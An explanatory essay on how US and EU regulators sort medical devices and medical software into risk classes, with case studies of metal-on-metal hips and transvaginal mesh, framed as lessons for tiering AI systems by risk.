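# Medical device risk classes and what they teach about tiering AI systems by risk

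## How medical devices and medical software are put into risk classes

A medical device's risk class determines how much evidence its maker must produce, and how much outside review it must pass, before it goes on sale. The word "device" covers most medical products that are not drugs, including tongue depressors, wheelchairs, scanners, artificial hips, pacemakers, and software that reads scans or calculates doses. No regulator has the staff to put all of these products through clinical trials, and some, such as elastic bandages, do not need them. Risk classes let regulators focus on the products whose failure would do the most harm.

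Congress created the US device classes in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, and the European Union has its own system. The EU AI Act applies the same idea to AI systems, sorting them into tiers by risk, and several developers of the most capable models have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. These AI tiers are only a few years old, while device classes have fifty years of cases to learn from, including devices that regulators classed too low and devices that doctors came to use in ways their class didn't account for.

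### The three American classes

The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, the current text of the 1976 law, classifies devices by the controls needed to give "reasonable assurance" that they are safe and effective. A device belongs in Class I if the basic rules for all devices provide that assurance. It belongs in Class II if those rules are not enough, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows enough to write further requirements that would provide it. A device belongs in Class III if too little is known to say that these lesser controls would work, and it also supports life, is very important in preventing damage to health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

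A device's class depends on both how much harm it could do and how well regulators understand it. A poorly understood device that can do little harm may stay in Class I, and a dangerous one can move to a lower class once regulators learn how to control its risks.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives a tongue depressor as an example of Class I, a powered wheelchair of Class II and an implantable pacemaker of Class III. The basic rules, called general controls, apply to all three classes unless the FDA grants an exemption. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* page lists these rules, which require makers to register their factories, list their products, follow good manufacturing practice and report injuries, among other things. Makers of about 74% of Class I devices don't have to send the agency an application, according to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical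 Device* page.

Special controls are the further requirements for Class II. The FDA writes them for one type of device at a time, and they can include performance standards, particular tests, warnings on the label, patient registries or surveillance after sale. But many Class II types, if not most, have no special controls, as Kim (2026) observes in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, a law review article hostile to the FDA's whole approach to AI. One example is the type that covers radiation therapy machines.

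| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Tongue depressor | Powered wheelchair | Implantable pacemaker |
| Controls | General | General and special | General, plus premarket approval |
| Usual route to market | No application | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval (PMA) |
| What the maker must show | That it follows the general rules | That the device is equivalent to one already on sale | That the device itself is safe and effective |
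| Standard application fee | None if exempt | $28,653 | $636,732 |

The fees are for the year ending September 2027 and come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page. Small businesses pay a quarter of these amounts. Applicants also bear the separate cost of producing evidence. Dubin and colleagues note that a PMA requires a clinical trial, while a 510(k) application often relies on bench tests and description.

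### Clearance by comparison

510(k) clearance is named after a section of the statute. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling the device, and claims "substantial equivalence" to an older device, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it is equivalent. If the materials, design or energy source differ significantly, the maker must supply data showing that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device, and the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device that passes falls into the same class as its predicate and must meet the same requirements, according to a 1986 FDA staff memorandum, *Premarket Notification Review Program*.

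Congress did not define substantial equivalence in 1976, and the FDA read the phrase broadly. It let makers cite as predicates devices that had themselves been cleared through 510(k), a practice Congress wrote into law in 1990. According to *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011), a review by the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, the FDA has to decide in a PMA review whether a device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, but in a 510(k) review it has to decide whether the device is equivalent to another one "whose safety and effectiveness may never have been assessed". The chains of predicates run back to products on sale in 1976, and the FDA's records were too poor for anyone to trace them.

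The maker also does not have to pick a good predicate, and the FDA cannot dictate the choice. A cleared device can serve as a predicate unless the agency takes it off the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. The FDA estimated that 29% of cleared devices had never gone on sale or were no longer available, yet all of them could still serve as predicates. The agency did not know how many had left the market because of safety problems and how many because they sold badly.

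The arrangement lets makers improve their products without a full review, because a new device can be better than its predicate and still count as equivalent. Congress expected the standard to rise slowly as devices on the market improved. Without this arrangement, the FDA would have had to run thousands of premarket approvals or reclassify new devices one at a time, and in 1976 it didn't have the capacity for either.

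As a result, 510(k) became the normal route for devices that get a review. Dubin and colleagues counted an average of 2,825 clearances and 31 original premarket approvals a year between 2008 and 2017.

### Premarket approval and the De Novo route

For a PMA, the law calls for well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones "where appropriate", from which qualified experts can conclude that the device does what the maker claims. The FDA may also accept other valid scientific evidence if it is sufficient. In practice the evidence varies a good deal. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) reviews earlier research on the American and European systems, including a study of 78 cardiovascular devices that received premarket approval between 2000 and 2007. About two-thirds of the approvals rested on a single study, and only 27%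 of all the supporting studies were randomized. Some of this is unavoidable, since a blinded trial of a heart pump is hard to run. Class III guarantees evidence about the device itself, but that evidence may be weaker than people expect for drugs.

The 1976 law also put every new type of device into Class III automatically, however low its risk, unless it was equivalent to a device already in a lower class. The De Novo route lets novel devices of low or moderate risk be placed in a lower class. At first, a maker could use it only after the FDA had rejected a 510(k) application for the device. Since 2012, a maker that finds no suitable predicate can apply directly, according to the FDA's *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)* database.

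The applicant must explain why general controls, alone or with special controls, would be enough. An applicant that proposes Class II must also draft the special controls. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* page, a successful application creates a new device type with its own classification regulation, and the device becomes a predicate for later devices. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in Class III and the maker may not sell it.

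The first maker of a new type of device therefore does the work of getting it classified and pays a standard fee of $191,020. Competitors can then clear their products against it for about 15% of that fee. Few companies go first. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* summary reports 69 De Novo submissions in fiscal 2025, compared with 4,151 under 510(k).

### Europe's four classes

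The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker determines the class by applying a list of rules to the device's intended purpose, the EU's term for intended use. Under these rules, the class depends on factors such as how far the device enters the body, how long it stays there and whether it delivers energy. Rule 11 covers software. A stethoscope is in Class I, a hearing aid in IIa, a lung ventilator in IIb and a pacemaker in III.

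For most Class I devices, the maker checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark that allows sale across the EU, with no outside review beforehand. Sterile devices, measuring devices and reusable surgical instruments are partial exceptions. For Class IIa and above, the maker must hire a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines the technical files for a sample of devices in Class IIa and most of Class IIb, and for every device in Class III.

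The step from Class I to Class IIa matters more than the others because from Class IIa up, someone other than the maker has to agree. That is a notified body, which the maker chooses and pays, not a public agency like the FDA.

Kramer and colleagues described the system under the EU's older directives, when notified bodies could approve a high-risk device after limited testing showed that it worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. In one comparison they reviewed, 23 high-risk devices won approval in both the United States and Europe. All 23 were approved in Europe first, by an average of three and a half years, though some of the European dates were estimates. These figures predate the present regulation, which requires more clinical evidence than the directives did.

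### A grid for software

Rules about entering the body or delivering energy are little help with a program, which does neither. Software does harm through what people do with its output. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, proposed a grid for software that does a medical job without being part of a physical device. One side of the grid is the seriousness of the patient's condition. The other is the weight that the output carries in the medical decision. As the FDA reproduces it, Level IV has the highest impact on patients and Level I the lowest:

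| What the output does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

Output "treats or diagnoses" when someone will act on it at once or very soon. It "drives" management when it helps a clinician diagnose or treat a patient, or flags patients who need attention first. It "informs" management when it only adds to what the clinician knows.

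Kim mentions a Brainomix program that analyses strokes in the first six hours. A stroke is a critical condition, so the program belongs in the "critical" column. If doctors give treatment based on its output alone, it is at Level IV. If it assists a specialist who is reading the same scan, it is at Level III. The same code could be at either level, because the level depends on what the maker says doctors will do with the result.

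Kim compares this program with SnoreSounds, which analyses snoring. Snoring can be a sign of sleep apnoea but rarely calls for urgent care, so SnoreSounds would probably be Level I or II on the IMDRF grid. The FDA puts both programs in Class II, which Kim takes as proof that the American classes no longer reflect risk. That goes a little too far, because Class II was always meant to cover a wide range of risk, with special controls to distinguish between the devices in it. The criticism is valid where those controls are missing.

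The grid is not law. When it appeared, the legal publisher JD Supra pointed out that it changed no legal requirement in any member country, and eleven years later the IMDRF (2025) still called it a "possible" framework. Software engineers also use a separate set of safety classes, from the IEC 62304 standard, that determine how carefully a maker must develop its code.

### Types, stated uses and off-label use

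The FDA assigns classes to about 1,700 generic types of device rather than to each product individually. A maker finds the type that seems to fit its product, proposes it with supporting documents, and gets that type's class if the FDA does not object. Some types are very broad. Kim points out that the type for radiation therapy machines also includes a simple mechanical clamp that holds the patient's head still.

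Fit depends mainly on intended use, meaning what the maker says the product is for. The FDA's example is a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. The label may add a narrower "indication for use", such as making incisions in the cornea. A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate but can have different indications, provided that they do not amount to a new intended use. The distinction is not sharp, and the FDA has usually decided it in the maker's favour. In a count cited by the Institute of Medicine, about 12% of 5,063 submissions for Class II and III devices from 2005 to 2007 had a different indication from the predicate, and the FDA found that the intended use had not changed in more than 99% of those.

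Off-label use means using a device for a purpose it was not cleared or approved for. It is generally legal in the United States, where the FDA regulates what manufacturers sell and advertise but leaves doctors free to use a device as they think best. Manufacturers are not allowed to promote off-label uses, though they may well profit from them.

The 510(k) route has a gap because the FDA must judge a device's intended use from the label its maker proposes. If officials think doctors are likely to use the device in another way that could cause harm, they can require a statement about that use in the labelling, but they cannot refuse clearance because of it. A maker can therefore leave the riskier use off the label and have the device reviewed for the safer one.

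The Institute of Medicine's example is biliary stents, small tubes that hold open a bile duct. The patients who need them usually have advanced cancer and a short time to live, so it matters little whether the stents would last for years, and the FDA cleared them through 510(k). The same stent would have needed a PMA for use in a blood vessel, such as one in the leg, because those patients live long enough for it to fail. By one estimate, up to 90% of biliary stents went into blood vessels. The Institute of Medicine found no data on off-label use of cleared devices that could show whether this did patients more harm than good.

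### Recall classes run the other way

The FDA also sorts recalls into three classes, but in the reverse order. Class III devices carry the most risk, while Class III recalls are the mildest. The FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* page defines a Class I recall as a situation with a "reasonable probability" of serious harm or death. In a Class II recall, the likely harm is temporary or reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In a Class III recall, harm is unlikely. A Class III pacemaker or a Class II wheelchair could therefore be the subject of a Class I recall.

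The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* page counts repairs, new labels and warnings to patients as recalls, so a recalled product may stay in use. Surgeons often leave a recalled implant in place because removing it can be riskier. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves; the FDA can order one but has rarely needed to.

### Four questions for any classification

How well a risk class protects people depends on who assigns it, which description of the product they rely on, what triggers a review of the class, and what happens to products already in use.

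In the United States, the FDA sets the class of each type of device, usually after hearing from a panel of outside experts, but the manufacturer proposes which type its product belongs to. In the EU, the manufacturer applies the classification rules itself, and for Class I devices nobody has to check the chosen class before the product goes on sale.

Both systems start from the maker's stated purpose, so a class can fit the use on the label but not the use most patients get, as with the stents.

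The FDA can move a whole type of device to a higher or lower risk class when new information appears, either on its own initiative or at someone's request. It must first publish a proposed order with the evidence, hold a panel meeting and consider public comments. Changes to a single product get less scrutiny. The maker largely decides whether a modification is big enough to need a new 510(k) submission, and the Institute of Medicine warned that a series of small changes can leave a device quite different from the one the FDA cleared.

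In 1976 Congress let devices already on the market stay on sale while the FDA worked out how to classify them, including those that would end up in Class III. Putting a device in a higher class can require its maker to produce evidence or stop selling it, but does nothing for patients who already have the device implanted.

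## Metal-on-metal hips: a high-risk class that was not enforced

In an artificial hip, a ball on a stem in the thigh bone turns in a cup fixed to the pelvis. The cup normally has a plastic lining, but in a metal-on-metal hip both surfaces are metal, usually an alloy of cobalt, chromium and molybdenum. Surgeons used these hips before 1976, so the special rules for devices already on sale applied to them. The FDA put them in Class III in 1987, but makers could still bring new ones to market through 510(k) until 2016.

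### How old types stayed on the easier route

A Class III type that was on sale before 28 May 1976 needs no premarket approval until the FDA formally calls for applications for that type. Makers then have 90 days to file. Until the call, the exemption also covers any new device that the FDA finds equivalent to an old one. A hip designed in 2005 could therefore be exempt if its chain of predicates led back to a device sold before the 1976 cutoff. A Class III type with no such predicate needed premarket approval from the start.

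In 2004 the implant maker Biomet used both routes for the same metal shell, which could hold either a ceramic or a metal lining. In September it filed a PMA application for the ceramic version. Two weeks later it sent the FDA a 510(k) submission for the metal version, which the agency cleared in December. In the clearance letter, the FDA gives the device's class as III and finds it "substantially equivalent" to older devices. Biomet's *510(k) Summary* (2004) lists "None provided" for both clinical and non-clinical testing. The full file did contain a summary of problems with this type of device and reports from an FDA database.

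### Congress's deadline and the GAO's count

By the late 1980s the FDA had still not required premarket approval applications (PMAs) for many of the old Class III device types. In 1990 Congress told it to gather evidence on each type and decide by December 1995 whether to keep it in Class III or move it to a lower class. The FDA then had to set a schedule for requiring PMAs for the types that stayed in Class III.

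In 1994 the FDA sorted 117 device types into groups. It gave 15 of them high priority because they presented an unreasonably high risk and nobody was resolving the questions about their safety or effectiveness. The 15 included both types of metal-on-metal hip, with and without a cemented cup. The FDA planned to propose rules for all 15 by 1996.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Medical Devices* (2009) that the FDA reviewed 342 Class III submissions through 510(k) in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 and cleared 228. The cleared devices included spinal screws, automated defibrillators and 20 metal-on-metal hips. FDA databases listed 66% of the 228 as implantable, life-sustaining or a significant risk to patients, compared with 25% of cleared Class II submissions.

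Class III status did make some difference. The FDA found 29% of Class III submissions not equivalent to their predicates, compared with 3% of submissions in the lower classes. But for the devices that passed, manufacturers had shown only equivalence to a predicate.

By October 2008 the FDA had moved 45 of the 117 types to a lower class and required PMAs for 53. The other 19 were still unsettled, including four of the 15 high-priority types. That was more than a quarter of the high-priority types, compared with about 15% of the rest. This was partly because 44 of the 117 types were hardly used anymore, so the FDA could require PMAs for them without much argument.

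FDA officials told the GAO that they would finish as resources and priorities allowed, and gave no date. Resources were a constraint, since the agency estimated that in 2005 it spent about $18,200 reviewing an average 510(k) submission and $870,000 reviewing a PMA. The FDA was also under little pressure to decide, because sales continued in the meantime.

### The ASR and its 95 ancestors

The best-known hip to reach patients this way was the ASR XL, made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. It had a large metal ball, a one-piece metal cup and a sleeve joining the ball to the stem. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (UNI FEMORAL)* (2011) lists a 510(k) number from 2008 for one version, with balls 57 to 63 mm across.

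*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) found 95 different devices in the ASR's chain of predicates. Makers had withdrawn or recalled some of them, as Redberg, a cardiologist, explained in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). A design can therefore fail in patients and still support the clearance of its successors. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (2023) cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a recalled predicate.

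A maker can also cite several predicates, or only parts of them, for one device. A new hip might take the size of its ball from one predicate, its cup from another and its sleeve from a third. Each feature has a precedent, even if no surgeon has ever implanted them together.

The combination of ball and cup matters in a hip because the two wear against each other. Britain's device regulator reported in 2010 that the size of the ball and the angle of the cup both affected how well metal-on-metal hips performed. A later study of British patients found that hips with larger balls failed more often within five years. Evidence about a small ball in one cup is therefore of little use in judging a large ball in another. Over a chain of 95 devices, differences that each look minor can add up to a hip quite unlike those of the 1970s.

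### What the registries found

As the metal surfaces rub together, they shed tiny particles and release cobalt and chromium ions. These can inflame or destroy the tissue around the joint and loosen the implant. The patient may then need a revision, a second operation to replace some or all of the implant.

Laboratory tests were a poor guide to this. In its proposed order in the Federal Register (2013), the FDA wrote that wear tests could underestimate the wear in patients by a factor of ten. Much of the useful evidence came instead from national joint registries, which record hip operations and whether the patient later needs a revision. The same notice gives the Australian registry's 2010 figures:

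| Ball and cup surfaces | Patients needing revision within seven years |
|---|---|
| Metal on metal | 6.3% |
| Metal on plastic | 4.2% |
| Ceramic on ceramic | 4.0% |
| Ceramic on plastic | 3.7% |

The ASR did much worse than the average metal-on-metal hip. DePuy recalled it in August 2010, citing data from the registry of England and Wales that showed about 13% of ASR XL hips needed revision within five years. Surgeons had implanted roughly 93,000 ASR hips worldwide, including a resurfacing version.

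UCSF said the rate of repeat surgery for metal-on-metal hips was "at least four times" that of traditional ones. The Australian figures imply a ratio of about 1.5, so UCSF's figure is probably for the worst models or a longer follow-up.

Badly placed cups do not explain all the failures. *Assessment of Patients with a DePuy ASR Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacement* (Fernández-Valencia, Gallart and colleagues, 2014) reports on 83 ASR cups followed for an average of 2.9 years at a Barcelona hospital. Eight needed revision, although the surgeons had set every cup at a correct angle.

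The FDA put the ASR XL recall in Class II, the middle category for recalls, although many patients faced another major operation.

### Similar hips under premarket approval

In hip resurfacing, the surgeon keeps the top of the thigh bone and caps it with metal instead of replacing it with a ball on a stem. The cap turns in a metal cup, so the contact surfaces are much like those of the ASR. But the FDA did not count resurfacing hips among the old exempt types, so they needed a PMA. The Birmingham Hip Resurfacing System, the first to apply, went before an advisory panel in September 2005 and received approval in May 2006.

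The second was Corin's Cormet 2000. The FDA staff's briefing for its advisory panel shows some of what this kind of review involves. Corin had planned to compare its patients with a control group receiving a different hip during the same period, but did not enroll one. It later used patients from an earlier trial of a ceramic hip instead, and changed its definition of success after it knew its own results. The staff asked the panel how far these changes might have biased the findings.

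Of 302 procedures with at least two years of follow-up, 24 (7.9%) had needed a revision. The revision rate was 12.8% in women and 5.5% in men, and it reached 17.3% with the smallest components.

Requiring a PMA might not have stopped the ASR, since the FDA approved another device with metal-on-metal surfaces, the Cormet, through that process in 2007. But the agency knew how often the Cormet failed, and in which patients, before it allowed general sale. Comparable figures for the ASR came from registries after tens of thousands of operations.

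### Two petitions to lower the class

While the FDA delayed, manufacturers tried to have the hips moved down to Class II, which would have made the 510(k) route permanent. In August 2001, an FDA panel voted five to two against the first petition from the Orthopedic Surgical Manufacturers Association (OSMA), which represented most makers of metal-on-metal hips. The panel wanted longer follow-up and better wear tests. It also pointed out that the metal particles from these hips were much smaller than the debris from other hips, and that nobody knew what they did in the body.

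The panel considered PMAs a low priority, however, according to *Metal Hip PMAs Low Priority, But Data Lacking for Class II Status*, a report in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet. The FDA (2002) denied the petition in September 2002 but did not call for PMAs. Metal-on-metal hips thus remained in Class III because there was too little evidence, and they were sold through a route that did not require makers to provide better evidence.

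OSMA filed a second petition in August 2005, arguing that metal-on-metal hips served similar patients and carried similar risks to metal-on-plastic hips, which were already in Class II. Designs and manufacturing had improved since the 1970s, and many of the early hips had lasted for years anyway. The association could also point to the FDA's own panel, which had favoured Class II in 1982 before the agency overruled it.

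The main difference between the two kinds of hip was wear, and OSMA claimed that metal surfaces wore much more slowly than plastic ones. But slower wear does not show that metal hips are safer if their debris is more harmful. In the section of the petition called *Regulatory Control of Risks*, OSMA conceded that the effects of metal ions were "not well understood". It proposed to control the risks of the hips with 18 technical standards and eight FDA guidance documents, and to address the metal ions with a label warning about patients with poor kidney function.

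The FDA (2006) sent an interim reply the following March and was still reviewing the petition in October 2008. The agency's 1994 plan based the timetable for final rules partly on whether anyone had petitioned for a lower class. A petition could therefore help makers even if it failed, because the hips stayed on the 510(k) route while the FDA considered it. In January 2013 the agency concluded that the evidence did not support Class II and proposed to require PMAs.

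### The 2016 order

The FDA had taken smaller steps before then. In April 2009, three months after the GAO report, it ordered makers to submit what they knew about their devices' safety and effectiveness. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) reports that in May 2011, nine months after the ASR recall began, the FDA ordered makers to study patients who already had the implants. In 2012 Congress simplified the procedure for requiring PMAs, but the final order still came three years after the proposal.

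| Event | Date | Years before the final order |
|---|---|---|
| FDA puts metal-on-metal hips in Class III | September 1987 | 28 |
| FDA lists them as high priority | May 1994 | 22 |
| Congress's deadline for settling the class of old types | December 1995 | 20 |
| Panel finds too little evidence for Class II | August 2001 | 14½ |
| GAO urges the FDA to finish | January 2009 | 7 |
| DePuy recalls the ASR | August 2010 | 5½ |
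| FDA proposes to require PMAs | January 2013 | 3 |

The FDA's final order of February 2016 gave makers until 18 May to apply. Makers that met the deadline could keep selling hips already on the market during the review, and the others had to stop. Several commenters on the proposal had wanted the FDA to remove all of these hips from the market, but the agency considered the deadline sufficient.

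One commenter asked the FDA to confirm that injured patients could still sue. The agency declined to give a general answer, but described two Supreme Court rulings that treat 510(k) clearance and premarket approval (PMA) differently. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court let patients bring state-law claims over the design of a device cleared through 510(k), because that review had not imposed specific federal requirements on the design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a PMA does impose such requirements, and blocks state claims that would add to them. Makers that had avoided the cost of a PMA by using the 510(k) route did not have that protection.

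## Vaginal mesh: a hernia device that acquired a new use

Metal-on-metal hips were in a high class whose requirements the FDA did not enforce. Surgical mesh was in Class II, which suited its original purpose, and it stayed there while surgeons and then manufacturers found new uses for it. Mesh is a thin, porous sheet, usually plastic, that surgeons implant to reinforce weak tissue. Surgeons have used it to repair abdominal hernias since the 1950s, and by 2010 American surgeons were also placing it through the vagina in more than 250,000 operations a year. This is function creep, in which a product gains uses that regulators did not consider when they classified it.

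### Surgeons changed the use first

The new operations treated two common conditions. In stress urinary incontinence, a woman leaks urine during physical activity. In pelvic organ prolapse, the tissues that hold up the bladder, womb or bowel weaken, often after childbirth, and the organ bulges into the vagina. The older operations for prolapse stitch the woman's own tissue back into place, but the repair often fails. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (Geynisman-Tan and Kenton, 2017) reports that 17% of women need a second operation within ten years.

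Mesh seemed an obvious remedy for prolapse because it worked well in hernias and surgeons thought of prolapse as a kind of hernia, according to Ng-Stollmann, Fünfgeld and colleagues (2020), in *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants*. According to the FDA's *Surgical Mesh for Treatment of Women with Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (2011), gynaecologists began to repair prolapse with hernia mesh in the 1970s, through an incision in the abdomen. In the 1990s they began to place it through the vagina, for both prolapse and incontinence, cutting the mesh to shape themselves. This was off-label use, so it needed no review. Manufacturers responded to the demand by selling mesh in the right shapes.

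### Why each clearance looked like a small step

For that they needed 510(k) clearance, and so a predicate. The main steps were:

| Year | Product | What was familiar | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Mersilene mesh | Surgeons had used it for hernias since 1954 | Little |
| 1996 | ProteGen sling | Surgical fabric that supports weak tissue | Shaped to support the urethra |
| 1998 | TVT | A sling for the same condition | A tape based on a different hernia mesh |
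| 2002 | Gynemesh PS | Mesh, already common in pelvic surgery | Shaped for prolapse |
| 2004 | Apogee and Perigee | Mesh for prolapse | A kit with tools for inserting it |

The FDA's definition of surgical mesh covers any screen implanted to reinforce soft tissue or bone "where weakness exists". That includes mesh for a sagging vaginal wall as well as mesh for a hernia. From 1992 the FDA therefore cleared prolapse meshes under the general mesh type, according to the Federal Register's *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2014). The wording on the labels gradually changed from general soft tissue repair to phrases such as "reconstruction of the pelvic floor". ProteGen's label used the phrase "pubourethral support" and did not mention incontinence.

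The tests also came from hernia repair. In its 1999 guidance, the FDA asked makers how much pulling and pressure a mesh could take before it tore, but not how it behaved under repeated strain, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* (Mironska, Chapple and MacNeil, 2019). The agency asked for bench and animal tests but not for new clinical studies.

The pelvic floor moves and stretches far more than the strength tests for hernia mesh allowed for, and the vagina reacts to mesh differently from the abdominal wall. Mironska and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put the same mesh in both places in sheep. The vaginal mesh shrank twice as much and became stiffer, with more scarring around it. In women, mesh can wear through the vaginal wall or into the bladder, and it can tighten and make sex painful. Surgeons may need several operations to remove it, and the pain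 may continue afterwards. The strength tests could not have predicted most of these problems.

The kits added another risk because their needles, used to pull the mesh into place, could pierce an organ or a blood vessel. The FDA classed the needles as Class I manual surgical instruments.

### A withdrawn ancestor with a hundred descendants

ProteGen's maker stopped selling it in 1999 as complications mounted (Garcia and Monlezun, 2015, *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants*). By then the FDA had cleared other slings, including TVT, as equivalent to it. Those clearances remained valid, and ProteGen itself could still serve as a predicate for new devices.

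*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of 77 meshes, for all uses, that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. It found 400 earlier devices, and 97% of the meshes in the network descended from six products sold before 1976. Mersilene had 183 descendants, and ProteGen had 103. Of the 74 new meshes with a traceable predicate, 12 descended from at least one of three meshes that their makers had recalled for flaws in design or materials. ProteGen was not one of those three. As with the ASR hip and its 95 ancestors, a surgeon could not easily see a recall three generations back, because each clearance document lists only the immediate predicates.

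A device isn't necessarily bad because the earlier device it was compared to was bad. TVT's manufacturer claimed that it was equivalent to ProteGen, and TVT became a standard treatment for incontinence. The claim of equivalence didn't mean that TVT shared ProteGen's faults, but it didn't show that TVT was safe either.

### No trials at clearance

In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (2017), Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues searched FDA databases for every later device that relied on the clearances of Mersilene and ProteGen. They found 61, and none of the submissions to the FDA contained clinical trial evidence.

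The researchers then looked for the first randomized trial of each product, using a list of 37 trials from a published review. They could match the trial to a clearance date for 29 products. None of these trials had appeared before clearance. The median delay was five years, and the longest was 14. The search probably missed some products, especially ones no longer on sale. The researchers could not make the same check in Europe, where the approval files are closed.

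Ng-Stollmann and colleagues report that surgeons around the world wrongly assumed the FDA had checked that the mesh implants were safe in clinical use. Johnson & Johnson began selling its Prolift mesh in 2005, three years before the FDA cleared it, according to a Bloomberg report that Heneghan and colleagues cite.

### What the trials eventually found

Mesh did help, mainly in the front wall of the vagina, where the bladder bulges through. Geynisman-Tan and Kenton describe a randomized trial of 389 women that compared mesh with stitches alone. The repair succeeded in 61% of the women with mesh and 35% of those with stitches alone. Mesh also caused more complications. *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery* (Ellington and Richter, 2013) reports that surgeons pierced the bladder in 3.5% of mesh operations and 0.5% of the others, and that new stress incontinence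 followed in 12.3% and 6.3%, respectively.

Reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of trials, reached similar conclusions. Its 2007 review found that mesh in the front wall of the vagina gave better anatomical results, but there was too little evidence on how the women felt. Its 2016 review found that fewer women with mesh had symptoms of prolapse again, but that repeat operations and bladder injuries were more common with mesh.

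The FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011) was less favorable about the benefit. It noted that most studies counted a repair as successful only if the anatomy was close to ideal, which most women do not need to feel better. Quality of life improved about equally with and without mesh, and mesh seemed to add no benefit in repairs of the back wall or top of the vagina.

PROSPECT, a British trial with 1,348 women at 35 centres, also found no difference in quality of life. Its critics object that many of the surgeons had little practice with mesh and that some of the techniques are now obsolete. Those objections are fair if the question is how well mesh can work when experts implant it, but they matter less to a regulator, who has to consider the surgeons who will use the product.

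In further studies ordered by the FDA and published in 2021 and 2022, meshes from Boston Scientific and Coloplast were about as safe and effective as stitches after three years, according to the agency. The FDA still judged that the benefits of mesh did not outweigh its risks, because only women with mesh face the risk of it wearing through surrounding tissue. These two companies' meshes therefore probably added a risk without a lasting benefit to most women, but it is not known whether the same is true of many other meshes.

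### From the first warning to the end of sales

The FDA first warned doctors about vaginal mesh in October 2008, after more than 1,000 reports of complications in three years, and described serious complications as rare. In July 2011 it corrected itself, saying they were "NOT rare". It had received 1,503 reports about prolapse mesh in 2008–2010, more than five times as many as in the previous three years. The agency acknowledged that wider use and greater awareness could account for some of the increase.

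That September, an expert panel favoured moving vaginal prolapse mesh to Class III. Some surgeons had already objected in a letter covered in WBUR's *Surgeons Challenge FDA Warnings On Vaginal Mesh* (2011). They called parts of the FDA's analysis flawed and wrote that mesh "may be the best option" for certain patients. The consumer group Public Citizen wanted the agency to go further, and its *FDA Proposal Fails to Protect Women From Dangers of Surgical Mesh* called for an immediate recall, since a higher class would mainly affect future products.

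In January 2012 the FDA began ordering manufacturers to study the meshes they were selling. Heneghan and colleagues checked what had become of 119 such orders by March 2017:

| Outcome | Orders |
|---|---|
| Maker stopped selling the device | 79 |
| Maker removed the use in question from the label | 26 |
| Maker was studying the device | 11 |
| Other | 3 |

Seven studies covered the 11 active orders. Only one was randomized, and none had reported results. The orders took many poorly tested products off the market, but women who already had those implants lost the best chance of learning how the implants would perform.

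The FDA proposed the higher class in 2014 and made it final in January 2016. About 50 commenters asked for a ban, a recall or a suspension of all surgical mesh. The agency refused in *Obstetrical and Gynecological Devices; Reclassification of Surgical Mesh* (2016). Nobody had established that the mesh was safe and effective, which was enough to raise its class. To order a recall, the agency needed evidence of a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, and it did not think it had enough.

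Manufacturers had until July 2018 to apply for premarket approval and could keep selling in the meantime. Only two companies tried to keep selling mesh for the front vaginal wall. In February 2019 a second panel advised that mesh should work better than stitches at three years and be about as safe. That April the FDA rejected the applications and ordered both companies to stop selling. In a statement carried by the American Hospital Association (2019), the FDA said it had decided it needed evidence that mesh "worked better than surgery without the use of mesh".

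More than 10,000 people signed a petition for continued, selective use of the mesh, and Ng-Stollmann and colleagues criticise the FDA for acting before the three-year results were in. Those results later showed that mesh was similar to stitches rather than better, so it would have failed the panel's test anyway. It is less clear whether the test was right, because a treatment that is no better on average may still help women whose first repair has failed. In 2020 most countries in mainland Europe still allowed vaginal mesh, and guidelines there favoured it mainly for such cases.

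Sales ended ten and a half years after the first warning, but many surgeons changed their practice much sooner. In one survey, 90% of American specialists had used vaginal mesh for prolapse before the 2011 notice, and 61% still used it afterwards. Regulators could issue that notice without changing the device's risk class.

### Why incontinence slings stayed in Class II

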